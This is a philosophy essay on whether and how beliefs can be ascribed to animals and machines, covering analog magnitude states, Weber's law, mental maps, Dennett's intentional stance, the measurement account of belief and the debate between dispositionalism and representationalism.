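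A more familiar definition helps only partly. Suppose the program defines boiling water as water that is bubbling, very hot and giving off a white mist. Most people who think that water is boiling probably think something like this. Suppose the program also has a rule that anyone who believes there is mist in a room with a painting will take the painting out. The program will then predict that Mike is about to move the painting. But Mike is preoccupied. He has noticed that the water is boiling but hasn't thought about the mist.

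This is easy to fix, because the programmer can add a symbol for boiling. Reports of beliefs about beliefs are harder. Barnden's *A Viewpoint Distinction in the Representation of Propositional Attitudes* discusses a notation in which the formula for "Mike believes that Jim's wife is clever" uses a function that turns a concept of any person into a concept of that person's wife. The function only helps describe Mike's belief, and the formula doesn't imply that Mike knows about it. But in the formula for "George believes that Mike believes that Jim's wife is clever", the function becomes part of what George believes. George then seems to be thinking about functions from concepts to concepts, which few people other than logicians do.

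Barnden concludes that such mistakes may be tolerable when a person or program uses the notation to think about others and get along with them, because most of the resulting predictions will still be right. But when a theorist uses it to describe how believers think, the same mistakes make the theory false, and the theorist may not notice that they have made any psychological assumptions.

We can use a belief report to predict what the believer will do or to describe how it thinks. A passer-by who says that a dog believes the cat is in the tree wants to know what the dog will do next. She can expect it to stay by the tree whether or not it has the concept of a cat or a tree. A biologist who uses the same sentence in a theory of how dogs think needs evidence that the dog has both concepts.

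## Internal states whose format differs from that of a sentence

A dog's internal state may be more like a rough sketch of the garden, with a blob high up in the oak, than like a sentence. If so, it differs from a sentence in *format*, which is how a representation encodes information and how its parts can combine. A biologist who looks for evidence that the dog has the concepts of a cat and a tree assumes that its state has one part that functions like the word "cat" and another that functions like the word "tree".

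### Why a different vehicle can carry the same content

Two clocks can have the same content in different formats, just as an English sentence and an Italian one can mean the same thing in different words. A digital clock showing 3:40 and an analog clock with its hands in the matching positions are both right at twenty to four and wrong at any other time. Their formats differ because the hour hand turns further as the hour gets later, while the digits stay the same size.

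Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, distinguishes claims about the format of mental vehicles from claims about the format of their content. Claims about content format depend on which abstract objects best model what a thinker can do. Rational numbers model temperatures well because there is always another temperature between any two, while whole numbers are enough for the players in a basketball team. Philosophers who say that thoughts have sentence-like contents mean that sentence-like objects capture a pattern in thinkers' abilities. A large neural network might produce that pattern without containing anything like a sentence. Beck thinks that the format of a vehicle often explains the format of its content, but that this claim needs its own argument.

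Pictures are a harder case than clocks. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, allows that a very long sentence could capture a picture's information by giving the colour of every point, at least in the weak sense that someone could rebuild the picture from the sentence. Beck, in *Can we really know what animals are thinking*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, denies that such a list of colours would translate the picture, because the *Mona Lisa* depicts a smiling woman and the list is about coloured points. Similarly, instructions for typing out a newspaper's front page are about which keys to press, not about the news.

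He is right about the list, but some sentence about the woman might still have the same content as the painting. It would have to distinguish her smile from all other sly smiles, and English has no words for most of them. We could say "she is smiling like that" and point at the painting, but then a listener would have to see the painting to understand the sentence.

### Analog magnitudes and Weber's law

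People can see at a glance that there are three strokes on a page. If there are 29 and someone erases one, they won't notice unless they count, but they can easily see that 29 strokes are more than ten. Many psychologists and philosophers explain this with *analog magnitude states*, which represent quantities such as number, duration, rate and area. On Beck's account, something in the system gets larger or smaller along with the quantity it represents. Ann would have a similar system if she poured a spoonful of water into a jar for each bird that visited her garden. She could tell from the water level that more birds came today than yesterday without knowing how many.

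Discrimination of this kind follows *Weber's law*. Whether a creature can tell two quantities apart depends on the difference between them relative to their size. If n₁ is the smaller number and n₂ the larger, the creature can tell them apart when

(n₂ − n₁) / n₁ > k,

where k is a threshold that varies between creatures and kinds of quantity. Suppose that k is 0.2.

| Numbers | Difference | Difference divided by the smaller number | Can the creature tell them apart? |
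|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 10 and 13 | 3 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 20 and 23 | 3 | 0.15 | No |
| 20 and 26 | 6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 28 and 29 | 1 | 0.04 | No |

The creature can tell 10 from 13 but not 20 from 23, although the difference is three in both cases. When the numbers double, the difference must also double for the creature to tell them apart equally well.

A sharp threshold is a simplification. Experimenters show a subject the same pair of quantities many times and choose a criterion for success, such as a correct answer on 75 per cent of trials. A lower criterion gives a lower threshold. Beck quotes the psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, who say that performance should in theory never fall to chance, so that even a baby, given enough trials, would do slightly better than guessing when comparing 10,001 black dots with 10,000 grey ones.

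Adults also have exact number concepts, so we need evidence that their approximate states are something different. Beck's *Between Perception and Thought* cites a brain-imaging study by Dehaene and colleagues that compared approximate questions, such as whether 4 + 5 is closer to 8 or to 3, with exact ones, such as whether 4 + 5 equals 9 or 7. Approximate questions were associated with activity in the intraparietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and exact ones with activity in the inferior frontal cortex and the angular gyrus. Imaging alone can't show that either kind of arithmetic depends on these areas, but studies of brain damage also suggest that the two kinds are separate. Lemer and colleagues found that parietal damage impaired approximate arithmetic and spared exact arithmetic, while damage to language areas at the front of the brain did the reverse.

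The long-tailed hummingbird often flies more than half a kilometre to find nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon, the flower is still empty, and if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. The best time to return depends on how fast the flower refills and how long ago the bird emptied it. For example, a flower that produces 2 units of nectar an hour holds 6 units three hours after being emptied, while one that produces 4 units an hour holds only 4 after one hour. In an experiment by Gill with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits close to the best schedule. Beck argues that the bird could do this by multiplying an analog magnitude for rate by one for duration, with no sentence-like state involved. He adds that the bird can't be relying on perception, because the nectar is out of range of its senses.

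The experiment is good evidence that the birds keep track of time and reward, but weaker evidence about the format in which they do so. A bird that learned to wait as long as it had waited before its last good meal might keep nearly the same schedule without multiplying anything. Errors that grow in proportion to the quantity, as Weber's law predicts, are better evidence about format, since we wouldn't expect them from a system that counted exactly.

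### Whether "there are about ten" has the same content

Suppose a creature with a threshold of 0.2 sees ten seeds. It can't tell ten from 9, 11 or 12, but it can tell ten from 8 or 13. We might report that it believes there are about ten seeds. The word "about" reflects the creature's imprecision but doesn't specify a range. If a host says about ten guests are coming, whether 8 or 13 guests would make this false depends on why the number matters.

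"There are between 9 and 12 seeds" is more definite, but this range comes from the threshold the experimenters chose. If they had required correct answers on 60 per cent of trials instead of 75, the range would have been narrower, even though nothing in the creature's head would be different. So the range can't simply be the content of its state.

The creature's state might instead represent exactly ten, but imprecisely. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that we perceive precise magnitudes even though we can't reliably recognise them again. On his view, someone who looks at 29 strokes perceives 29 without being able to say which number it is. Suppose a state usually caused by ten seeds occurs when there are 11. The state is inaccurate if it represents exactly ten, but accurate if it represents about ten. Tests of discrimination don't settle which of these it represents, because they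 measure which quantities a creature can tell apart, not what would make its state true.

The phrase "about ten" also combines an exact number word with a hedge. Someone who understands "ten" usually knows that it is one more than nine and twice five. The brain-damage findings suggest that approximate states don't depend on this knowledge, even in people who have it. This is a difference in how the sentence and the state are built, and as with the clocks, the two may or may not share a truth condition. But an *exact* match is hard to establish because neither has a definite range.

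### The generality constraint

According to the philosopher Gareth Evans, thoughts have parts that a thinker can recombine. Anyone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep can also think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry. Evans called this the *generality constraint*, and many philosophers use it as a test for having concepts.

Beck has argued that analog magnitude states fail this test. Suppose a pigeon can distinguish two quantities only if their relative difference is at least 0.2. It can represent 10 pecks as fewer than 13, and 12 pecks as fewer than 15. If it could swap the parts of these thoughts, it could also represent 12 pecks as fewer than 13. But the relative difference between 12 and 13 is only 0.08, so the pigeon treats them alike. A person who can't see the difference between 28 and 29 strokes can still think that 28 is fewer than 29 because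 she has learned to count, which the pigeon has not.

Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that pigeons probably lack concepts of numbers but could have "numerical-ish" ones. Gray proposes that these concepts are diffuse, so that 38ish is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish. A pigeon that treats 38ish and 40ish alike is then correct rather than missing a thought, and its concepts can meet the constraint. If each concept were centred on a particular number, so that 37ish was less than 38ish, the pigeon would still be missing some thoughts.

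"Less than" works oddly for diffuse concepts. With a threshold of 0.2, 10ish isn't less than 12ish, and 12ish isn't less than 14ish, but 10ish is less than 14ish. English phrases with "about" behave rather similarly, so if Gray is right, they may fit the pigeon's state better than exact number words do. Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, questions the test because she thinks creatures whose thoughts recombine only to some degree may still have concepts of some kind. The pigeon's failure with 12 and 13 therefore needn't show that it has none.

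### Content without concepts

If the pigeon does lack the relevant concepts, we need to know whether we can use ours to say what it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), many philosophers accept a *conceptual constraint*, the principle that we should specify what someone thinks using only concepts she has. Anyone who breaks this constraint makes the mistake that Barnden called imputation.

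A state has *nonconceptual content* if a creature can be in it without having the concepts we need to specify what it represents. Perception is the usual example, since people can see more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Many philosophers say that the states of animals and infants also have nonconceptual content.

Heck has pointed out that this could mean two different things. On the *state view*, a perception and a belief can have the same kind of content, but only the belief requires its subject to have the relevant concepts. The dog's state could then exactly match the passer-by's sentence, even if the dog has no concept of a tree. On the *content view*, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content, so no state like the dog's could have exactly the content that a sentence expresses.

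Bermúdez objects that the state view doesn't explain why only belief should require concepts if perception and belief have the same kind of content. A supporter of the state view can point to the different roles that perception and belief play in a creature's life, but must then explain why only belief's role requires concepts. The obvious explanation is a difference in content, but it isn't available if contents are sets of possible worlds. All content is then nonconceptual, as Stalnaker accepts, because people can believe things without knowing what a possible world is.

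### Why we can't say what animals think

Danón considers how to report the belief of a dog that is trying to dig up a bone. We could say it believes there is a bone underground, but the dog presumably doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, or that they are organs that can heal. "There is food underground" avoids this problem but is too general, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables and gnaws only bones. Every other phrase we try seems to go wrong in a similar way.

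Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, accepts that animals have states with determinate contents that influence what they do, but holds that we can't at present express those contents precisely in words. He considers four explanations for this limit.

- **Insufficient time.** Researchers may simply need longer. Beck replies that in forty years they have learned a great deal about animal cognition but have come no closer to finding the right sentences.
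- **Muteness.** Animals can't tell us what they think. But we can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by repeatedly offering her both, and we can do similar experiments with animals.
- **Unfamiliar contents.** Animals may think about the world in ways that are strange to us. Beck points out that a historian can come to understand what Aristotle meant by "psyche", and a physics student can learn what "inertia" means. He also cites Susan Carey's evidence that humans share with other animals some basic ways of representing objects and agents.
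- **Nonlinguistic format.** Animal thoughts may not have the structure of sentences. Beck favours this explanation.

Teaching an animal some language doesn't necessarily reveal what it thinks, as the case of the chimpanzee Sarah shows. When researchers showed her a person struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick rather than a key, and when the person was stuck in a cage, she chose the key. They concluded that she had concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others doubted that these human concepts fitted her. Researchers also taught Sarah a rudimentary language, but The Conversation reports that this only replaced the question of what she thought with the question of what her words meant.

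Beck's explanation is that translating sentences depends largely on matching words. Someone who doesn't know German can't tell what "Schnee ist weiss" means from hearing it once. If she also hears people accept "Schnee ist kalt" and "Milch ist weiss", she can work out what the separate words mean and then what the sentence means. If an animal's thought has no parts that match our words, we can't translate it precisely, any more than we can translate the *Mona Lisa*. Beck claims only that animals don't think in anything like human sentences, not that they think in pictures.

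Danón thinks Beck dismisses unfamiliar contents too quickly. She uses Dennett's distinction between *expressing* a thought, which means finding words with the same content, and *describing* it, which means explaining how it differs from anything our words express. Historians can describe what Aristotle meant by "psyche" in long notes, but they may never find a modern phrase that expresses it. If so, people can try and fail to express unfamiliar contents for much longer than forty years. She also points out that, by Beck's own account, language is poorly suited to expressing the basic representations that humans share with animals, perhaps because these representations divide up the world differently from words.

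She concludes that both explanations are partly right. A difference in format makes us expect the wrong combinations. For example, saying that a pigeon believes there are 12 suggests that it could also think that 12 is fewer than 13. A difference in content makes us pick out the wrong things or the wrong features of them, as when we use "bone" for whatever the dog is digging up. A sentence could have either problem without the other.

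Crelier (2020), in *Expresar en palabras el pensamiento animal*, disputes the claim that we can't put animal thoughts into words. Beck contrasts animals with two people watching snow fall, each of whom can be confident that the other is thinking that it's snowing. Crelier replies that reports of human thoughts are imprecise too, so the difference is one of degree. If a bird can remember when and where it hid some worms, we have good grounds for saying, "The bird remembers where it buried the worms."

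A scientist could accept that report and still agree with Beck that it isn't exact. His argument rules out precise translation but allows approximations, and an approximation may be enough if a true ascription requires only similarity.

### Maps

Beck's argument depends on whether an animal's thoughts have parts that match words. Maps are a useful test because they have parts and rules for combining those parts, but aren't sentences. In *Thinking with Maps*, Camp (2007) observes that people use maps, charts and diagrams all the time, while philosophers of mind concentrate almost entirely on language and often assume that thought has a similar structure.

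Suppose the dog has an internal map of the garden with markers for the oak, the shed, the gate and the pond. The positions of the four markers fix six distances, one for each pair of landmarks. For n landmarks there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, so ten landmarks would have 45. If the owner moves the gate, the dog only has to move one marker, and the map then shows three new distances. A sentence could list all six distances, joined by "and", but someone would have to correct three of them separately. The list could also include distances that no flat map could show to scale, such as five metres from the shed to both the oak and the gate, but twenty metres from the oak to the gate.

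Sentences have other advantages over maps. "The gate is between the shed and the pond" doesn't specify the distances, but a map drawn to scale has to put the gate at a specific point. An ordinary map also can't show that the cat is in the oak *or* under the shed, or that if it's under the shed, it isn't hungry. A mapmaker could put a question mark in both places, but would then need to explain that exactly one is right. It's even harder to see how a map could show that Ben believes the cat is in the oak.

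Camp traces such differences to structure. A sentence like "the shed is red" joins a name to a predicate, which have different roles, and the whole sentence can become part of a longer one, as in "Ben denies that the shed is red". On a map, a marker's position relates it to everything else at once, without this hierarchy. Camp thinks maps still have a kind of grammar. What a seating chart represents, for example, follows by rule from the names and their positions. So a thought can be structured, and perhaps support some logical inference, without having a sentence's structure.

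"The dog believes the cat is in the tree" could be a good report of what the dog's map represents. If the map marks the cat at the oak, its content may entail that the cat is in the tree while also giving the distance to the shed. "The dog believes that the cat is in the oak or under the shed" is riskier, because it may attribute a kind of content that the dog's map can't have. Some evidence suggests that such thoughts come late even in humans. According to Beck, children fail the simplest tests of reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" before 17 months, and a more demanding one until they are three. Animals have had limited success in similar tests. Failure may also come from poor memory or attention, so these tests can't establish that the thoughts are missing.

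### Ascribing beliefs to animals

Some philosophers doubt that we should ascribe beliefs to animals at all. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reconstruct their argument as follows:

1. We are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if we are justified in ascribing *specific* beliefs to them.
2. We are not justified in ascribing specific beliefs to animals.
3. Therefore we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to animals.

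The first premise seems plausible because knowing only that a dog has some belief doesn't help us understand why it is barking up a tree. We need to know what it believes.

Davidson defended the second premise by arguing that a belief's content depends on the believer's other beliefs. He held that a belief is about squirrels only if the believer has endless other beliefs about them, most of which are true. Since nobody thinks a dog has endless beliefs about squirrels and trees, Davidson concluded that it has no beliefs about either.

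Stich's argument relies on his view that the more a believer differs from us, the less we can say about what it believes. He allows that a dog could have beliefs, even if far fewer than ours, but he thinks we share too few of them to say what they are.

Starzak and Newen reject both premises. They think beliefs are states that carry information, are *decoupled* from any particular reaction, and can combine with other information and with different desires. Suppose Harry believes that the sun is shining. If he wants a tan, he goes to the beach, and if he is worried about skin cancer, he stays at home, so we can't predict what he'll do from this belief alone. By contrast, some ants carry dead ants out of the nest whenever they smell oleic acid, so the smell is enough to predict what they'll do.

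Learning isn't enough to show that a state is decoupled. When a predator walks towards a piping plover's nest, the bird draws it away by pretending to have a broken wing. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, so they have some control over what triggers the display. But once a plover has identified something near its nest as a predator, it always does the same thing. Starzak and Newen therefore think the plover's state combines information and instruction, without the independence that a belief needs.

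To distinguish beliefs from such states, Starzak and Newen look at patterns of behaviour over time. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes birds that hide both worms and peanuts. If they get hungry within a few hours, they look for the worms, which they prefer. Once enough time has passed for the worms to go bad, they go to the peanuts instead. If they notice rivals watching them hide food, they later move it somewhere else. The same information about where the food is can therefore lead a bird to eat it, leave it or move it. According to Starzak and Newen, such a pattern justifies saying that an animal has belief-like states even before we can say exactly what it believes, so the first premise is false.

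Against the second premise, they argue that we can ascribe contents that are approximate but good enough to explain what an animal does. Bermúdez (2003), in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures*, suggests one way to begin, which resembles Papineau's formula. We work out which state of affairs would make the animal's action succeed, and then ask how the animal thinks of it. For the birds, that state of affairs is the worms no longer being good to eat. The birds might think of the worms as rotten, or only as not worth a visit. If a bird avoided old worms when looking for food but still used them to distract a rival, that would be some evidence that it represents the worms' condition separately from whether to go to them.

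This method doesn't require animals to think in sentences, and it allows states to be more or less belief-like. To apply it to the dog under the oak, we could call the dog away for dinner and see whether it goes straight back, or let it see the cat on the shed roof and watch whether it leaves the oak. If the dog can use what it knows about the cat in these different ways, we have grounds for ascribing a belief about where the cat is, but if it can only bark at the foot of whatever its quarry has climbed, it is more like the plover.

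## True ascriptions with no matching internal sentence

If the dog passes these tests, we have good grounds for saying it believes that the cat is in the tree, but we still don't know whether any single state inside it has that content. A computer program is easier to examine. In *A Cure for the Common Code* (1978), Dennett reports a chess program designer's remark that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many kinds of explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

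A simple imaginary chess program shows how this can happen. It always chooses a move that lets its pieces reach as many squares as possible, counting captures. Suppose White and Black each begin by moving the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. The white queen can now reach four squares, but from h5, on the edge of the board, it could reach 13. White's two best moves by this count are both queen moves, which give its pieces 39 squares, while the best move with any other piece gives 38. Anyone who played against this program would soon say that it wants to get its queen out early, but its only instruction for choosing a move is to maximize the number of squares its pieces can reach.

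Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and the processes in their brains than in the chess program. Fodor replied that his theory requires an explicit representation only when an attitude is an episode in a mental process, as when one thought leads to another. The program never reasons from a thought about its queen, so Fodor can accept the designer's remark as a useful summary of how the program plays. How much he concedes depends on how many ordinary belief reports are like the designer's.

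### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, we calculate what happens in its circuits, which is hopeless during a game. From the *design stance*, we work out what its program does in the current position. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and we expect it to act rationally given those aims and beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is a believer, whatever it has inside. This is the best-known form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

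Critics complained that this turns beliefs into useful fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered that an interpretation can pick out something that is really there. One of his examples is a picture of black and white bars in which some dots are the wrong color. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

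Suppose the picture has 900 dots. A list needs 900 bits, one for each dot. We could instead say "bars" and add corrections for the wrong dots. If a proportion q of the dots is wrong, at random, the corrections need about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

| Proportion of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the corrections | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
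| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The pattern is still worth mentioning when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, no pattern is left. Similarly, a belief ascription can be true even if it gets some of the behaviour wrong. On this view, the designer's remark is true because it captures a pattern in how the program plays, and no part of the program has to match the remark.

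Two people might reasonably pick out different patterns, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with fewer. Dennett accepted that their interpretations of the same person could therefore ascribe different beliefs, and even lead to different predictions, with no deeper fact about which is correct. If so, "it believes the cat is in the tree" and "it believes there is something to chase up there" could both be good interpretations of the dog.

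*Superficialism about Belief* points out that on views like Dennett's, what a thing has inside doesn't matter in itself. Something made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved as a believer does. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list, and many people think such a machine would understand nothing. A defender of Dennett can reply that balsa wood could never behave like that and that the list would be too long to exist. But these limits on what anyone could build don't explain why the thing would be a believer if it did exist.

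### The beer in the fridge

Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of representationalism, describes a woman, Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and that there is beer where her roommate usually puts it. She would immediately agree to any of these and be surprised to find it false. If such sentences can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and place, with ten options for each, then a billion of them correctly describe Cynthia's beliefs.

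In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) uses the case to argue against a strong form of representationalism that he finds in Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. On this view, when someone believes that p, her mind normally contains a representation with the content p. That representation is either present or absent, and she acts because certain representations become active while others with similar contents don't. The view therefore implies that some definite number of the billion, perhaps one or perhaps 37, got Cynthia off the couch.

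Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls this the *Problem of Causal Specification*. He doubts that the mind works this way, so he doesn't think better brain scanners would solve the problem. Suppose someone says that Cynthia got up because she believes there is beer in the fridge. It would be absurd to scan her brain and reply that they are wrong, and that she really got up because she believes there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door.

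A representationalist could say that Cynthia has one rich representation, perhaps a labelled map of the kitchen, and that each of the billion sentences is a simplified report of it. Schwitzgebel objects that the report that she believes p would then be true whenever p followed from what she represents, which would credit her with too many beliefs. If her map contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but she won't believe this if she knows no geometry. The map would also be too complex for her to use all at once, so only part of it could be active when she stands up, and we would have to ask which part.

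These objections count against the strong view, but a more modest representationalist can accept some of them. If Bach is right that a that-clause can describe a belief without giving its exact content, "Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge" could be a true description of her map. A representation would still have caused her to get up, but it wouldn't determine which of the billion sentences is correct.

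### Weights and beliefs

On the *measurement account*, we use propositions to pick out a believer's states much as we use numbers to pick out weights. A person who weighs 150 pounds doesn't have the number 150 inside them, and a true ascription likewise doesn't require the proposition, or a sentence that expresses it, to be inside the believer. Paul Churchland, Hartry Field and Robert Stalnaker have compared ascribing a belief to stating a weight or a temperature, and Robert Matthews worked out a detailed theory of this kind in *The Measure of Mind* (2007).

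For weight, we can say exactly how the numbers relate to the objects. Let a ≽ b mean that a is at least as heavy as b, which we can test on a pair of scales, and let a ∘ b be what we get by putting a and b in the same pan. A measure of weight gives each object a positive number, w, such that

a ≽ b if and only if w(a) ≥ w(b), and
w(a ∘ b) = w(a) + w(b).

Heavier objects therefore get larger numbers, and combined objects get sums. To see how much choice this leaves, take a metal bar u as the standard, and suppose that three copies of a stone a balance five copies of u. By the second condition, 3w(a) = 5w(u), so w(a) is 5/3 of w(u), whichever number we gave to u. (If no whole numbers of copies balance exactly, we can use more copies to get as close as we like.) Once we have chosen a number for u, we have no choice about anything else. Any two measures w and w′ that meet both conditions are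 therefore related by

w′(a) = k × w(a),

where k is a positive number that is the same for every object. To go from pounds to kilograms, k is about 0.4536, so 150 pounds is about 68 kilograms. The two numbers describe one fact.

This also shows which features of the numbers reflect something about the objects. If one person weighs twice as much as another in pounds, she also does in kilograms, but whether her weight is a whole number depends on the unit. Similarly, some features of a that-clause may reflect something about the believer, and others only our way of describing her. The table lists what would correspond to each element of measurement in the case of belief.

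| | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| What we describe | Objects | A believer's states |
| Relations among those things | Being heavier, being combined | Causing other states and, together with desires, causing actions |
| What we describe them with | Numbers | Propositions |
| Relations that must correspond | Being greater, sums | Entailment, contradiction, and what would satisfy a desire if the proposition were true |
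| What remains up to us | The unit | Nobody has proved what this is |

The second row is a problem for the account. We can compare objects on scales before we assign them numbers, but we usually use that-clauses to identify beliefs and their effects. Decision theory comes closest to providing something like the scales. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, exactly one assignment of probabilities fits them, along with utilities that are fixed except for their unit and zero point. But Savage's theorem starts from a list of the possible states of the world on which the bets depend. We could use it to work out how confident Cynthia is that there is beer in the fridge, but not whether "there is beer in the fridge" describes her better than "there is Lucky Lager in the door". Her preferences would also have to be perfectly consistent.

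Tim Crane raises a different objection. He argues that the closest thing belief has to a unit of measurement is a language. An English speaker can pick out someone's belief with "snow is white" and a French speaker with "la neige est blanche", just as we can give a weight in pounds or kilograms. But these sentences express the same proposition, and no change of language would give the belief a different one. A belief with a different proposition would be true under different conditions, so it would be a different belief. Crane compares believing something to being someone's son. A son has one particular father, and no choice of unit could change who that is. So believing seems to be a real relation to a proposition, although weighing 68 kilograms isn't a real relation to a number.

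Some philosophers hoped that the measurement account would explain how beliefs can cause actions even though propositions are abstract and have no causal powers. A box's weight can break a shelf, but the number we use to measure that weight has no effects. If Crane's objection succeeds, beliefs are relations to abstract objects, and we still need to explain how they can cause actions.

The objection assumes that each belief has exactly one proposition, which Cynthia's case gives us reason to doubt. Crane's later work also makes this assumption easier to deny. Crane (2017) holds that a person's *worldview*, or entire attitude towards reality, can be less specific and less coherent than our reports suggest. The reports simplify the worldview and needn't correspond to individual belief states with determinate contents. Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, treat belief ascriptions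 as models of a person's unconscious dispositions. We may learn a lot about Cynthia from "she believes there is beer in the fridge", just as a physicist can learn a lot about a pendulum from a model that leaves out air resistance.

However, choosing between models isn't quite like choosing between units. We can convert 150 pounds to kilograms and back without losing anything, but we can't work out from "there is beer in the fridge" that the beer is Lucky Lager. This looks more like rounding a weight, and a rounded weight still approximates an exact one. Crane and Farkas doubt that our belief reports approximate anything so exact.

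### Dispositions or stored representations

Schwitzgebel's alternative is dispositionalism, the view that Cynthia's belief consists in her dispositions, including dispositions to feel as well as to act (Schwitzgebel 2022, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*). Cynthia will go to the fridge if she wants a beer, feel surprise if she finds none, and conclude that the fridge isn't empty. "There is beer in the fridge" and "there is Lucky Lager in the door" fit these dispositions equally well, as a rough outline and a detailed one can both fit the same coastline. Something in her brain must explain why she has these dispositions, but it needn't have a part for each belief.

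Schwitzgebel offers two more arguments against representationalism. The first concerns *tacit beliefs*. Cynthia presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in her fridge, and therefore fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on. Since she can't store infinitely many representations, representationalists usually say that she stores a few *core* beliefs and that her tacit beliefs are whatever she can quickly derive from them. But people can quickly derive things they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but she probably didn't believe it beforehand. He also sees no evidence that the mind has a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and doubts that anyone could test for one.

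The other argument is about in-between cases. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana and criticises a friend whose child does. But she is suspicious when her son comes home late with red eyes, and she might tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks she has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that he smokes and lacks others, and that once we have listed them, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it. If belief requires a stored representation, there ought to be a further fact about whether she has that representation.

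A case can also be unclear because of the sentence we use to ascribe the belief. Moore (2023) notes in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that someone may know that a few drops of water are falling without knowing whether that counts as rain. We may then hesitate to say she believes that it's raining because it is unclear what the word "rain" covers, even though nothing about her state is in doubt.

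Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that Schwitzgebel overlooks the difference between storing a representation and having access to it. Access comes in degrees, so a man who is gradually forgetting a name may still store it while finding it harder to retrieve. They also think people store beliefs in separate fragments. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could believe all three because he didn't bring them together. Similarly, the mother may store both the belief that her son smokes and the belief that he doesn't, and use them on different occasions.

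Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think we can test whether a belief is core or tacit. If someone stores "there are eight planets" but has to infer "there are fewer than 127 planets", they should be slower to judge the second, other things being equal. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that other things often aren't equal, so a slow answer doesn't show that a belief is tacit. Remembering an old password may take longer than working out that the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush, which nobody has stored as a belief.

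They also concede that on any version of representationalism that fits the evidence, ordinary yes-or-no belief reports will often be wrong. They think this counts against the reports, not the theory, because we should learn what beliefs are from science. Schwitzgebel thinks a theory of belief should capture what we care about when we ascribe beliefs. So even if both sides knew everything about Cynthia's brain, they could still disagree about what she believes.

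### The experiments

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support their view with experiments that they think only representations can explain. In one, Bruner and colleagues (1956) asked people to sort playing cards. Some had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others a pile of the cards that weren't diamonds and weren't hearts. Both instructions pick out the same 26 cards, but people given the second were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this second group's belief about the task contained two negations, so each time they saw a spade, they had to work out that it was neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups had different dispositions, but then has to explain where the difference came from.

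This is good evidence that the form of an instruction can affect how people carry it out. But the participants had just heard their instruction and were keeping it in mind as they worked. Cynthia's belief about the beer was in the background until she wanted one, and the experiment doesn't show that background beliefs have any particular form.

In Festinger and Carlsmith's (1959) experiment, people did a boring task, turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others who were waiting that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the people paid $1 believed both that they were good and that they had lied for almost nothing. The inconsistency was painful, so they changed their belief about the task without realising it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain in the same way why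 the mother is so hard on her friend.

The psychologist Daryl Bem explained the result differently. He proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. Someone who praised a task for only $1 may conclude that she liked it, while someone who received $20 can better explain her praise by the money. If Bem is right, a painful conflict between stored beliefs isn't needed to explain the result, and the participants may have had no settled attitude to the task until somebody asked.

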